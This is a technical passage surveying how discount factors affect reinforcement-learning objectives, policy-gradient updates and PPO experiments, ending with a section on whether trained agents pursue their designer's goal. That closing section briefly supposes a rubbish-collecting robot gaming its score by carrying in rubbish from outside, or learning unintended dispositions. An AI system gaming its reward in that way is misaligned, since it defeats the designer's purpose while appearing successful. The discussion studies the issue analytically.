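Direct comparisons are less common. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation in Continuing Tasks* (Descause, 2019), a master's dissertation, compared discounted and average-reward methods on three continuing tasks and found a clear advantage for average reward. This result supports average reward as a practical choice, but it does not show that the discounted problem is undefined.

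Average reward also has less theoretical support than the argument about function approximation might suggest. Naik writes that for off-policy control, where the agent learns about one policy while following another, average-reward methods have convergence guarantees only in the tabular case. One reason is that the average-reward counterpart of the DQN's target has no γ to shrink errors. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* notes that the resulting equations may have more than one solution. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) still describes the average-reward theory of temporal-difference learning as less developed than the discounted theory. An average-reward objective may therefore be well defined but hard to maximize with a neural network.

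### Are long episodes episodic "in name only"?

Atari games and most robot simulations are episodic, so the argument does not obviously apply to them. Naik and colleagues try to extend it by remarking that tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only" and continuing in spirit. They point to sparse rewards and long delays between actions and their consequences.

Those features make learning difficult, but the objective still exists. Even a game of 27,000 steps has a finite total score, and J_1 ranks any two policies by it. By the paper's account, the best representable policy is then well defined.

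Their case against starting states is also weaker for Atari, because the agent returns to the start after every game and its score is counted from there. The complaint that J_γ gives too much weight to the agent's early experience still applies. This makes J_γ a poor substitute for J_1, but both remain well defined.

Treating an episodic task as continuing can change which policy is best. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a conversion that replaces the terminal state with one that gives zero reward and sends the agent to a new start. The average reward is then the expected total reward per episode divided by the expected number of steps per episode, including the reset step. If all episodes have the same length, the average reward ranks policies in the same order as J_1.

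If episode lengths vary, average reward and score per episode can rank policies differently. A policy that earns 10 points in 9 steps has an average reward of 1 after the conversion, while one that earns 15 points in 19 steps has a lower average reward of 0.75 but a higher score per episode. Dewanto and Gallagher found that tabular agents reached the same performance with either formulation on two small tasks, but this does not hold in general.

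The difference can be large in standard robot simulations. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four algorithms on two versions of five simulations. In the continuing version, a fall brought a 10-point penalty and sent the robot back to the start, and later rewards still counted. In the episodic version, the agent maximized only the reward up to the fall. They ran the trained policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. In most cases, the policies trained on that version earned more reward per step and fell more often than those trained on the episodic version.

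On Humanoid, the SAC policy trained on the continuing version earned an average reward of 8.0 per step and fell about 164 times, while the one trained on the episodic version earned 6.2 and fell once or twice. On these figures, the first policy would have a far lower episodic score despite its higher average reward. It would collect roughly 500 points before a typical fall, whereas the second would usually survive to a 1,000-step limit and collect about 6,000.

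The remark applies better to HalfCheetah. In the usual version of this simulation, only the time limit ends an episode, so J_1 is the number of steps multiplied by the mean reward per step. If the influence of the start fades quickly, that mean is close to the long-run average. Dewanto and Gallagher likewise argue that, in general, a total over a fixed number of steps resembles average reward more closely than discounted return.

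Naik and colleagues also predict that methods that rely on episodes will do worse than methods designed for continuing tasks. Wan and colleagues provide some evidence that standard algorithms depend on episodes. They removed all resets from five simulations, and in three of them all four algorithms failed to learn a reasonable policy in most runs. Adding random resets, with a probability of 1% or less per step, generally improved the results. The resets freed robots that were stuck in bad positions and kept others close to familiar states.

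## How far the uncorrected update can stray from a good policy

The uncorrected update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective, but this matters in practice only if the update leads to worse policies. In one small task, it drives the agent towards the worst policy under both J_γ and J_1. With a tabular policy, however, it reaches the highest discounted return under fairly mild conditions.

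### A task where training approaches the worst policy

Nota and Thomas constructed an episode with two decisions and set γ to 0, so the critic's estimates include only the immediate reward. Each decision is between actions a1 and a2, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing a1 in every state. At the first decision, a1 earns 1 and a2 earns −1, and both lead to the second decision. There, a1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while a2 earns 2 but leads to a reward of −100.

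Always choosing a1 is best under either objective. With γ = 0, J_γ is the expected first reward, 2p − 1, while J_1 is 198p − 99. Both are highest at p = 1, where they equal 1 and 99, and lowest at p = 0, where they equal −1 and −99.

Each decision contributes p(1−p) times the difference between the values of a1 and a2.

| | Uncorrected update | Gradient of J_γ | Gradient of J_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
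| First decision | 2p(1−p) | 2p(1−p) | 2p(1−p) |
| Second decision | −4p(1−p) | 0 | 196p(1−p) |
| Total | −2p(1−p) | 2p(1−p) | 198p(1−p) |

The gradient of J_γ excludes the second decision, whose outer discount factor is 0. The gradient of J_1 includes the second decision and the large reward that follows it. The uncorrected update gives the second decision full weight but leaves out the large reward, so a2 looks better there by 4, which outweighs a1's advantage of 2 at the first decision. The total is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1, so training pushes p towards 0 and the returns towards −1 and −99.

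In this task, the update equals the gradient of −J_γ, the negative of the discounted objective. Unlike the gradient of J_1, the update omits the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. Raising p makes the reward of 100 more likely and the reward of −100 less likely. This effect contributes 200p(1−p) to the gradient of J_1, a hundred times the size of the update.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme. If the large reward comes one step after the second decision, any γ above 0.01 makes the update favour a1. But Nota and Thomas point out that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 or higher when the task is long enough.

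One way to build such an example is to add steps on which the agent's choice makes no difference. Suppose γ is 0.99, the second decision comes 69 steps after the first, and the large reward comes 459 steps after that. At the second decision, the critic's value for the reward of 100 is just under 1. This reduces the advantage of a2 from 4 to slightly more than 2, which is still enough to outweigh the first decision, so p falls towards 0 as before. J_γ is still higher with a1, because the loss of 2 at the second decision counts for slightly less than 1 when discounted to the start of the episode. The episode lasts about 530 steps, roughly half as long as one in a standard robot simulation.

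Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, give a two-state example in which the uncorrected update also learns a suboptimal policy. They correct the update at each state by multiplying it by the ratio of the state's discounted frequency to its undiscounted frequency. They estimate this ratio by averaging γ^t over the times at which the agent visits the state. If the agent visits a state at steps 5 and 300, the factors at γ = 0.99 are 0.95 and 0.05, and their average is 0.50. Averaging makes the correction less noisy than using γ^t directly. The agent learned the optimal policy in their example with the averaged correction.

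### Why tabular policies avoid this problem

In Nota and Thomas's example, the two decisions share a parameter, so learning at the second changes the agent's behaviour at the first. If each state had its own parameter, the agent would learn a1 at the first decision and a2 at the second. With γ = 0, this policy has the highest possible discounted return, 1, but its undiscounted return is −97.

*Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves that a policy update can give states any non-negative weights without lowering the discounted value of any state, provided the policy is tabular and the action values are exact. This result covers both the exact gradient of J_γ, which weights states by discounted visits, and the uncorrected update, which weights them by undiscounted visits. Whatever the weights, the update shifts each state's policy towards better-than-average actions,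 and the policy improvement theorem then guarantees that the new policy's values are at least as high in every state.

Learning can still stall in a state whose weight shrinks too quickly. If update i has step size α_i and gives state s the weight d_i(s), the policy is guaranteed to approach the best discounted values if and only if

Σ α_i · d_i(s) = ∞ for every state s.

This is the coverage condition. With a constant step size, a weight that shrinks like 1/i satisfies it, because the sum of 1/i grows without bound. A weight that shrinks like 1/i² has a finite sum and doesn't, so the policy in that state may stop improving before it reaches the best action.

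The proof by Wang and colleagues that the uncorrected update maximizes J_γ with a tabular policy depends on this coverage condition. They assume that an episode can start in any non-terminal state, so each state's share of the agent's visits is at least its starting probability divided by L, an upper limit on the expected episode length. With 100 equally likely starting states and L = 50, every state gets at least 1/5,000 of the visits. This share never shrinks to zero, so the condition holds for any constant step size.

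Coverage can fail when a task always starts in the same place, as many real tasks do. Laroche and Tachet des Combes tested a chain of ten states in which the agent can quit for a small reward or continue towards a reward of 1 at the end. From the start, quitting is worth 80% as much as reaching the end. Policy-gradient updates based only on the agent's own visits did not solve this task, with or without the outer discount factor. An agent that usually quits early rarely sees the later states, so it barely improves its behaviour there and continuing never looks worthwhile.

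Adding a bonus for random actions did not help, but a strong exploration bonus in the critic helped, as did updating the policy partly on data from a separate exploring policy. Restoring the outer factor would not solve this problem, because it gives late states even less weight.

### When the uncorrected update is faster

Wang and colleagues also compare how quickly the two updates approach the best discounted return. They consider a tabular softmax policy with a single best action in every state, and scale both sets of state weights to add up to 1. With the same constant step size, the remaining shortfall in J_γ eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The shortfall for the uncorrected update, divided by the shortfall for the exact one, approaches

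(1/n) · Σ_s D_γ(s)/D_1(s).

Here n is the number of non-terminal states, and D_γ(s) and D_1(s) are the discounted and undiscounted shares of visits to state s under the optimal policy. The uncorrected update is faster if this average is below 1.

In the formula, the probability of a bad action in a state falls more slowly if the update gives that state less weight, and a mistake there adds more to the shortfall if the state has a large discounted share. The exact update matches each state's weight to the effect of a mistake there, so each state contributes equally to the shortfall. This isn't always the fastest way to reduce the total shortfall, because the policy improves slowly in states with small weights.

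In one example, actions do not affect which of two states comes next, and the agent spends 80% of its time in the first state. At γ = 0.7, the ratio depends on where the agent usually starts.

| Usual starting state | Exact weights | Uncorrected weights | Shortfall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (99% of starts) | 92%, 8% | 80%, 20% | 0.775 |
| Second (99% of starts) | 30%, 70% | 80%, 20% | 1.936 |

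When the agent usually starts in the first state, the exact update gives the second state only 8% of the weight, so the agent learns slowly there. The uncorrected update gives the second state 20% and ends up with a smaller shortfall. When the agent usually starts in the second state, that state matters most for J_γ, but the uncorrected update still gives it only 20%, and the shortfall is nearly twice as large. Wang and colleagues confirmed these ratios by running both updates without sampling noise. In an episodic gridworld, changing the starting distribution gave ratios of 0.791 and 1.083.

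### Bounds for general policies

These convergence results do not cover policies that share parameters between states. For such policies, Wang and colleagues derive the bound proportional to 1−γ mentioned earlier from the difference in state visits. In an episodic task, the differences between the discounted and undiscounted shares of visits, added up over all states, come to at most

2L(1−γ).

The gap between the two updates is at most this quantity times an upper limit on the size of the exact update. That limit is L times the largest reward, times the number of actions, times a bound on how quickly action probabilities can change with the parameters. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes both error bounds ten times smaller. For continuing tasks, the bounds depend on how quickly the starting state's influence fades, rather than on L.

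In long episodes, the bounds are too loose to be very informative at the usual discount factors. The differences in visit shares can never add up to more than 2, but the bound on their sum is 20 when L = 1,000 and γ = 0.99. The bound on the gap between the updates is smaller than the limit on the exact update only if the effective horizon is more than twice L. At γ = 0.99, the expected episode length must therefore be below 50 steps.

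Wang and colleagues then show that if J_γ is smooth and the step sizes are small enough but add up to infinity, training with the uncorrected update keeps returning to policies where the exact gradient is small. The lower limit of the gradient's squared norm is at most a constant times (1−γ)², so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes this bound a hundred times smaller.

However, a small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. In Nota and Thomas's example, the gradient of J_γ is 2p(1−p), which goes to zero as the agent approaches the worst policy. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem's conclusion, even though training moves in the wrong direction throughout.

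### Tests with neural networks

Wang and colleagues compared the two updates in three tasks, using neural networks for both the actor and the critic. They used a simple actor-critic method without PPO's repeated passes over each batch, which kept the tests close to the theory. The corrected update weighted each step by γ^t and rescaled the weights to sum to 1.

CliffWalking was a continuing task on a 4×4 grid, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −5 for falling off a cliff. Both sent the agent back to the start. FrozenLake was an episodic task on a slippery 4×4 grid, with a reward of 20 for reaching the goal and −10 for falling into a hole. The third task was Acrobot, which has a continuous state.

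In all three tasks, the corrected and uncorrected updates generally had more similar learning curves and gradient estimates as γ approached 1. At lower discount factors, the uncorrected update often learned faster, although the corrected update improved faster at first in some CliffWalking runs. The results suggest that the extreme failure in Nota and Thomas's example is not typical, but three small tasks cannot show how common such failures are.

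### When shared parameters cause harm

The worst-policy example and the tabular guarantee differ mainly in whether states share parameters. When a change to shared parameters helps in one state but hurts in another, the state weights determine which state the update improves.

The same problem occurs in off-policy learning. *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (2018) describes a task in which two states look identical to the actor. A common method weights states by how often the policy that collected the data visits them, so it gives too little weight to one of the two states and learns the wrong action for both. This happens even with an exact critic, whereas following the true gradient leads to the best policy.

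Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* that the weights stop mattering when a policy can't be improved in any individual state, because every state's contribution to the update is then zero. A network flexible enough to represent such a policy can therefore settle on it under any weights. Graves and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why methods with incorrect weights succeed, especially with large networks. But the result doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a policy.

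Researchers disagree about how often shared parameters cause trouble in practice. Laroche and Tachet des Combes accept that Nota and Thomas's example applies to their updates too, but conjecture that neural networks avoid the problem because they can represent so many policies. Their algorithm did well with neural networks on a small navigation task, which they describe as a proof of concept. The algorithm also used data from an exploring policy, so the test provides little evidence about the uncorrected update on its own.

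Nota and Thomas argue that states reliably share a policy when the agent uses function approximation or cannot observe the full state. A larger network helps if the only problem is limited capacity, but not if two states produce exactly the same observation, because the network must then output the same action probabilities in both.

Even a conflict between states doesn't always cause harm. Wang and colleagues tested a 4×4 gridworld with exits in opposite corners, where a single parameter shifts the policy's probability toward either up and right or down and left. The best action is left in the cell to the right of the top-left exit and up in the cell below that exit, so improving the policy in one cell makes it worse in the other. The uncorrected update still reached the best discounted return this restricted policy can achieve, and it got there faster than the exact gradient.

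The other condition is a discount factor that is low for the length of the task. With a high enough γ, the exact and uncorrected weights are nearly equal, and the critic gives distant rewards nearly their full value. In the 530-step version of Nota and Thomas's example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the critic's value for the delayed reward of 100 from about 1 to about 63. The second decision then strongly favours a1, and the update pushes p towards 1.

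### What the guarantees imply for the score

The positive results of Wang and colleagues and of Laroche and Tachet des Combes concern the discounted objective J_γ, so they do not rule out a poor undiscounted score where the two objectives rank policies differently. Wang and colleagues also measured discounted returns in their neural-network tests, so their learning curves cannot show whether the undiscounted score was poor.

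Guo and colleagues bound the update's error against an undiscounted objective instead. They compare their version, which discards the end of each episode, with the gradient of average reward plus the extra term that their proofs require. For a tabular policy, the error bound has three parts:

- The first shrinks as the number of steps kept from each episode grows, because the starting state then matters less.
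- The second is proportional to 1−γ and comes from discounting the critic's values.
- The third is proportional to γ^k, where k is the number of steps discarded, and comes from the rewards missing after the episode ends.

Raising γ reduces the second part but increases the third. In an episode of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, γ^k is 0.37 if the algorithm discards the last 100 steps and 0.007 if it discards the last 500. At γ = 0.999, γ^k is still 0.61 after discarding 500 steps. The discount factor can therefore approach 1 only if episodes also become long enough to offset the increase in the third part. Nota's guarantee for a rising γ avoids this trade-off by assuming exact values for complete episodes.

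## Experiments on why discounting helps agents that are scored without it

The exact gradient of the undiscounted total, J_1, requires a critic with a discount factor of 1, but in practice a lower factor usually gives a better score. Zhang and colleagues made the main attempt to explain why in a study they posted in 2020 and published in 2022.

The experiments used PPO on six simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker, Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the state included the step number. For every algorithm and task, ten combinations of learning rates were searched, and results were then averaged over 30 runs. The search matters because γ changes the size of the values, so a learning rate that suits γ = 0.99 may not suit γ = 1.

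They also extended the guarantee behind PPO to the undiscounted case. The guarantee is a lower bound on performance after a policy change, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The penalty is proportional to γ/(1−γ)² with discounting and to the square of the longest expected episode length without it. For 1,000-step episodes and the same advantages, the penalty is about 100 times larger at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee for undiscounted PPO covers only much smaller policy changes.

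### Noise in the critic's targets

In the first series of experiments, Zhang and colleagues scored agents by undiscounted return and set the critic's discount, γ_C, to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. All agents omitted the outer discount factor, which is correct for the undiscounted objective J_1, so any bias came from the critic. The best γ_C was always below 1, and γ_C = 1 usually lowered performance.

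The critic in this version of PPO learns from the sum of all the rewards recorded after each step, which can be noisy. If this noise fully explained why discounting helps, reducing it by other means should make γ_C = 1 competitive.

Zhang and colleagues first replaced these long sums with one-step bootstrapped targets, which include only the randomness of the next state. At γ_C = 1, the change improved performance in four of the six tasks, so noise was part of the problem. But a γ_C below 1 still worked better.

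They then reduced the noise further by returning the simulator to the same state, trying extra actions and averaging the resulting targets. The actor's advantage estimates used no discount in this test, so γ_C affected only the critic's training. At γ_C = 0.99, the extra samples generally did not reduce performance. At γ_C = 1, they significantly reduced it in four of the six tasks.

This is surprising because averaging more samples would help if the critic's estimates were accurate. But the critic had not trained on the extra next states, so its estimates there depended on how well it generalized from the states the agent had visited. The results suggest that it generalized worse at γ_C = 1, and that its poor estimates hurt more than the reduction in noise helped.

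### Fixed horizons and shared layers

A lower γ_C reduces noise but also changes the values the network must learn. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues trained critics to predict the undiscounted reward over the next H steps. The network had one output for each horizon, all sharing the same hidden layers. The target for horizon i was the next reward plus the network's estimate for horizon i − 1 in the next state. A small H shortens the horizon, as a low γ_C does, but without multiplying the next state's value by a number below 1.

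They compared two designs:

| Horizons the network learns | Horizon the actor uses | Best choice of H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to H | H | Usually below 1,024 |
| Always 1 to 1,024 | H | 1,024 is almost always among the best |

In the second design, a small H shortens the actor's horizon, but the hidden layers must still support predictions up to 1,024 steps ahead. The benefit of a short horizon mostly disappeared. This suggests that the benefit in the first design came from what the hidden layers had to learn, known as the network's representation.

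The extra outputs don't seem to have overloaded the network. Agents with H = 1,024, which covers the whole episode, did about as well as agents with one-step targets and γ_C = 1, whose critics had a single output.

The comparison doesn't completely rule out noise as an explanation. Predictions over long horizons still tend to have noisier targets, and in the second design this noise reaches the shared layers whatever H the actor uses. The noise could therefore damage the representation even if the long-horizon values were no harder to represent.

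### Why distant rewards are harder to represent

Zhang and colleagues addressed this possibility with a calculation that used no sampling. They took a process with 100 states, no actions, and fixed rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each state had 30 random features, which stood in for the output of a network's hidden layers. To imitate states that a network confuses, they copied the features of some states to others and then added a little noise to all the features.

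For each γ, they calculated the true values v_γ and found the weighted sum of features that came closest to them. If X is the table of features and w the weights, the relative error is

min_w ‖Xw − v_γ‖ / ‖v_γ‖.

The average error over 10,000 random sets of features and rewards rose with γ. Both the values and the best fit were computed exactly, so noisy training targets cannot explain the increase.

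As a smaller example, suppose every step earns 1 and the network cannot distinguish a state with 10 steps left from one with 900 steps left. It must give both states the same value, and the best compromise is the average of their true values.

| γ | Value with 10 steps left | Value with 900 steps left | Best shared estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 8.3 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 100 | 54.8 | 64% |
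| 1 | 10 | 900 | 455 | 70% |

The network's failure to distinguish the two states matters much less at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count, so the two states have similar values.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that γ_C controls a trade-off between bias, variance and representation. Raising it reduces the bias relative to J_1, but makes the targets noisier and the values harder to represent. They don't claim that the difficulty always increases with γ, or that these are the only effects of discounting. Their calculation used random features, whereas a trained network can adapt its features to the values it predicts.

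### Accurate values and useful advantages

A critic can predict values well without helping the actor improve much. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that search for promising solar-cell materials. At γ = 0.99, the critics explained 92–94% of the variance in their training targets, but the mean reward stayed close to that of the initial random policy for all three algorithms tested. With a lower discount factor, the critics fitted their targets less well but the policies improved.

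The reward in this task is roughly the score of the newly chosen candidate, R(a), minus the score of the current one, R(s). A good choice therefore earns more now but leaves less room for improvement at the next step. If the value of a state is approximately μ − R(s), where μ is a constant, the one-step advantage estimate is

R(a) − R(s) + γ[μ − R(a)] − [μ − R(s)] = (1−γ)[R(a) − μ].

The paper estimates that at γ = 0.99, the signal that separates good choices from bad ones is a hundredth of its size at γ = 0. It notes that other details, such as rescaling the advantages, also affect learning. Still, it shows that how well a critic distinguishes between actions depends on more than the error in its values, which Zhang and colleagues calculated.

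Noisier training doesn't always need a lower discount factor (γ). *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents with TD3, an actor-critic method, at different levels of exploration noise. A higher γ gave more stable training and better results when there was a lot of noise, while a lower γ was better when there was little. The paper attributes this to long-term rewards being a steadier guide than immediate rewards, which random exploration disturbs. This result comes from one specialized application.

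### Discounting as regularization

A regularizer limits how closely a model can fit its training data, which can improve predictions when data are scarce. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that lowering γ has this effect in temporal-difference learning. Suppose that the real objective has no discount but the critic trains with γ. The error that drives each update can be rewritten as

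r + γV(s') − V(s) = γ · [r/γ + V(s') − V(s) − ((1−γ)/γ) · V(s)],

where r is the reward and s' is the next state. The first three terms in the brackets are the error for undiscounted training with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, as a penalty on the square of V(s) would. The strength of the pull is about 1% of the estimate at γ = 0.99 and 25% at γ = 0.8. With a matching change in the learning rate, the two procedures produce exactly the same sequence of parameters, even for a neural network.

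If discounting helps because it regularizes, low discount factors should be most useful when the agent has little data. Amit and colleagues tested this by training TD3 on MuJoCo tasks for at most 200,000 steps. They repeated each test 20 times and scored the final policies by their undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. The best discount factors were around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer steps.

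They also kept γ at 0.999 and penalized large weights in the critic instead of lowering it. This sometimes helped more than lowering γ, especially with little data, and sometimes less. So some of the benefit of discounting is available without shortening the horizon, but a standard weight penalty doesn't reliably provide it.

In tests on small grids, lowering γ improved value estimates most when the data covered the states evenly. Lowering γ acts as a penalty that applies to a state only when the training data include it, so rarely visited states get little regularization even though their estimates are likely to be poor. Lowering γ also helped more when the starting state's influence faded slowly, because a short sample then represents the whole task less well. But the bias from discounting also tends to be larger when that influence fades slowly, so the tasks that benefit most from regularization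 may also be those whose objective it distorts most.

An agent should need less regularization as it collects more data, which is a reason to raise γ during training. Amit and colleagues note that researchers had proposed such a schedule by 1997, and that OpenAI used a similar one for OpenAI Five, its 2018 system for the video game Dota 2. Nota's convergence theorem also supports raising γ, because doing so removes the bias relative to J_1.

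*AdaGamma* (2026) makes the discount factor depend on the state, so an agent can use a short horizon in some parts of a task and a long one in others. It cites the work on regularization as part of its motivation, but notes that this work does not explain how a deep actor-critic agent should learn a state-dependent discount factor.

Lowering γ has related effects when an agent learns from a fixed set of data. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans with them. Reducing the discount factor from γ to γ_l gives the same optimal policy as keeping γ and assuming that, with probability

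ε = (γ − γ_l)/γ,

each action sends the agent to a random state. For a reduction from 0.99 to 0.9, ε is about 9%. The random jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it affects the choice only by making the predicted consequences of actions less reliable.

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a lower discount factor is also equivalent to planning pessimistically over a set of possible models. Pessimism is useful when the agent cannot collect new data to correct an overoptimistic estimate. PPO collects new data after each round of updates, and the paper suggests that γ affects performance differently in offline and online learning.

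### Restoring the outer discount factor

In their second series of experiments, Zhang and colleagues scored agents by discounted return, so the missing outer factor was the only mismatch. They compared plain PPO with a corrected version that multiplied each update by γ^t. The 12 tasks combined two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with different discount factors.

Plain PPO did better in eight of the 12 tasks, even though the corrected version was designed for the objective being measured. The outer factor γ^t makes poor use of long episodes. At γ = 0.95, a 1,000-step episode has the same total weight as 20 steps at full weight. The learning-rate search makes it unlikely that the corrected version did worse merely because its updates were too small.

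Zhang and colleagues suspected that the late steps helped the network learn a better representation. To test this, they split the uncorrected update's weight of 1 into γ^t and 1 − γ^t, and gave the policy network two outputs with shared hidden layers. The first output chose the agent's actions and was trained with weight γ^t. The second was trained with weight 1 − γ^t and never controlled the agent. Training the second output was an auxiliary task, an extra problem that helps the network learn useful features. Late steps could then influence the agent's behaviour mainly through the shared layers.

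Zhang and colleagues report that this version improved on corrected PPO in all eight tasks where plain PPO had done so, and roughly matched plain PPO by the end of training in five of them. In the other three, which were Ant with γ at 0.9, 0.93 and 0.95, they acknowledge that the improvement was unclear. They suggest that the output controlling the agent learned too slowly in these tasks because the factor γ^t reduced its updates. Better representation may therefore explain much, but perhaps not all, of plain PPO's advantage.

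They then changed the tasks so that training on late steps would teach the agent the wrong behavior. The rewards flipped sign once γ^t fell below 0.05, which took about 300 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 60 at γ = 0.95. The flipped rewards had almost no effect on the discounted score, but plain PPO still gave them full weight in its updates.

Plain PPO now performed much worse than both other versions in 10 of the 12 tasks. With the step number in the state, the network could learn different behaviours for the beginning and end of an episode, but updates from late steps also changed the parameters that controlled early behaviour. The auxiliary version performed about as well as corrected PPO because the late steps did not directly train the output that chose its actions.

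Leaving out the outer factor therefore helps when what the agent learns from late steps is also useful early on, and hurts when the early steps require the opposite behavior. The result with reversed rewards does not show that plain PPO would have a poor undiscounted score. At γ = 0.95, about 94% of a full episode comes after the switch, so an agent scored by J_1 should give those steps most of the weight.

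Zhang and colleagues used only two robots because the other four were unsuitable for the reversal. On Walker, Hopper and Humanoid, episodes usually ended before the rewards changed sign, and the rewards on HumanoidStandup were too large. The 12 tasks are therefore less varied than they might seem. The neural-network tests by Wang and colleagues add three different tasks, on which the uncorrected update often learned faster at lower discount factors.

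### A learned correction

Che and colleagues argue that multiplying by γ^t wastes data when late states resemble early ones, because visits to the late states also provide evidence about how to act in the early ones.

Their averaged correction avoids this by giving a state the same weight whenever it occurs. In large tasks, an additional neural network learns these weights by predicting γ^t from the state. Because it minimizes the squared error, its best prediction for a state is the average of γ^t over all visits to that state.

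Che and colleagues proved that both corrections give the exact gradient of J_γ in the long run if the weights are exact. A learned average adds some error. On a 9×9 grid where they could calculate the correct weights, the learned correction still had less bias and variance than γ^t, and less bias than no correction.

They then compared uncorrected, γ^t-corrected and average-corrected agents on harder tasks. They trained the agents with a discount but mainly reported undiscounted returns. The trends were similar for discounted returns.

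| Tasks | Algorithm | Result of the averaged correction |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole and continuous Mountain Car | Batch actor-critic | Faster learning than both alternatives |
| Acrobot | Batch actor-critic | Similar to both alternatives |
| Four MuJoCo robots | PPO | Matched uncorrected PPO, while γ^t reduced final performance |
| Point Mass and continuous Mountain Car | PPO | Clearly better than uncorrected PPO |
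| A real UR5 robotic arm | PPO | Slightly better than uncorrected PPO, as was γ^t |

The MuJoCo results, averaged over ten runs, support the finding by Zhang and colleagues that γ^t can hurt performance. They also show that the weights that theory prescribes need not be the cause, since the averaged correction is meant to approximate the same weights without the same drop in performance.

The averaged correction depends on the network's input. If the state includes the step number, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, no state occurs at two different steps. A perfectly trained correction network would then output γ^t, and the two corrections would be the same. Averaging helps because it treats similar states at different times as interchangeable.

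### When early and late states look alike

To see where a correction might matter, Che and colleagues measured how much the distribution of starting states differed from that of states in the training data. They proved that the missing outer factor can cause a large bias in the state weights only if this difference is large.

| Task | Average distance between the distributions |
|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 |
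| Walker | 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 |
| Point Mass | 0.27 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 |
| Continuous Mountain Car | 0.56 |

The averaged correction helped PPO on Point Mass and Mountain Car, where the distance was large. It did not help on Swimmer within two million steps, although the distance there was slightly larger than on Point Mass. Che and colleagues suggest that training may have been too short, or that a large distance is not enough to make the correction useful.

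The small distances for Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah make sense because a running robot repeats the same movements. If each state were as likely at one step as at any other, the averaged correction would multiply all updates by the same number and leave their direction unchanged. A tie between corrected and uncorrected PPO on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare when late states differ from early ones, as in a game with successive levels.

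A short horizon also does less harm when movement is repetitive. A gait that covers more ground in the next 100 steps will usually cover more ground in 1,000, if the robot doesn't fall. The first series of experiments by Zhang and colleagues therefore shows that discounting can make learning easier when J_γ and J_1 favour similar behaviour, but not that an agent with a discounted critic would learn to give up reward now for a larger reward 500 steps later.

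In the genetic-algorithm experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, a good policy must change its choices as the solution improves. Higher discount factors improved the final policies on long strings but made learning less stable. Performance over the whole of training was best with γ = 0.99 and a constant subtracted from every reward.

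## Whether the trained agent pursues the designer's goal

Suppose a designer trains a robot to collect rubbish in an office overnight. The designer wants the office to be clean by morning, and might score the robot by the number of items in the bin at the end of the night. Training uses something else, such as the discounted count or the uncorrected update. The trained policy has its own dispositions, including what the robot would do in an office it has never seen.

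A discount can make any two of these differ. In the table, the robot can spend its first 300 steps fetching a trolley that would let it collect more items later, but γ is 0.99, so a gain 300 steps away has a weight of only 5%.

| Pair | How a discount can separate them |
|---|---|
| Goal and score | A discounted score would almost ignore items collected after 500 steps, although the designer cares only about the morning. If people were waiting to use the office, the plain count would be the worse measure, because it ignores speed. |
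| Score and training | Fetching the trolley raises the total count but can lower the discounted count. |
| Goal and training | Training can favour a quick, superficial clean. It can also fail to encourage a slow way of cheating, such as carrying in rubbish from outside, that would raise the score. |
| Training and disposition | The robot may learn a general tendency to hurry, or only a habit of ignoring trolleys. |
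| Score and disposition | In a new office, the robot may ignore a trolley that is ten steps away and would raise the count. |
| Goal and disposition | A robot that has learned to hurry may leave awkward corners dirty even when it has plenty of time. |

Theorems about J_γ and J_1 mostly concern the gap between the discounted training objective and the undiscounted score. They don't show what a trained network will do in unfamiliar situations.

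### Is γ a preference?

One view is that a discounted learner acquires an unintended preference for sooner rewards. This description applies most literally to agents that compare discounted values when they act. A well-trained DQN, for example, passes up a larger, later reward because its value estimate for that reward is lower. An agent that plans by searching through future steps applies γ while deciding, so changing γ after training would immediately change its choices. It would not affect a trained DQN, because the network's value estimates already include the discounting.

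An actor doesn't calculate a return when it acts, and the experimenter can delete the critic after training. This supports the opposing view, that γ describes how the algorithm assigns credit during learning rather than the goal the agent pursues. A low γ makes it harder for the agent to learn that early preparation leads to later rewards, but it need not give the agent an intrinsic preference for early rewards.

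In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin therefore learns to recognize and collect rubbish, but need not learn to seek reward. Training also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, the agent may learn to seek red objects. The essay doesn't mention discounting, so applying its argument to γ extends it.

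An agent that took the quick option throughout training may have learned to value speed, nearby objects or familiar routes. These dispositions produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

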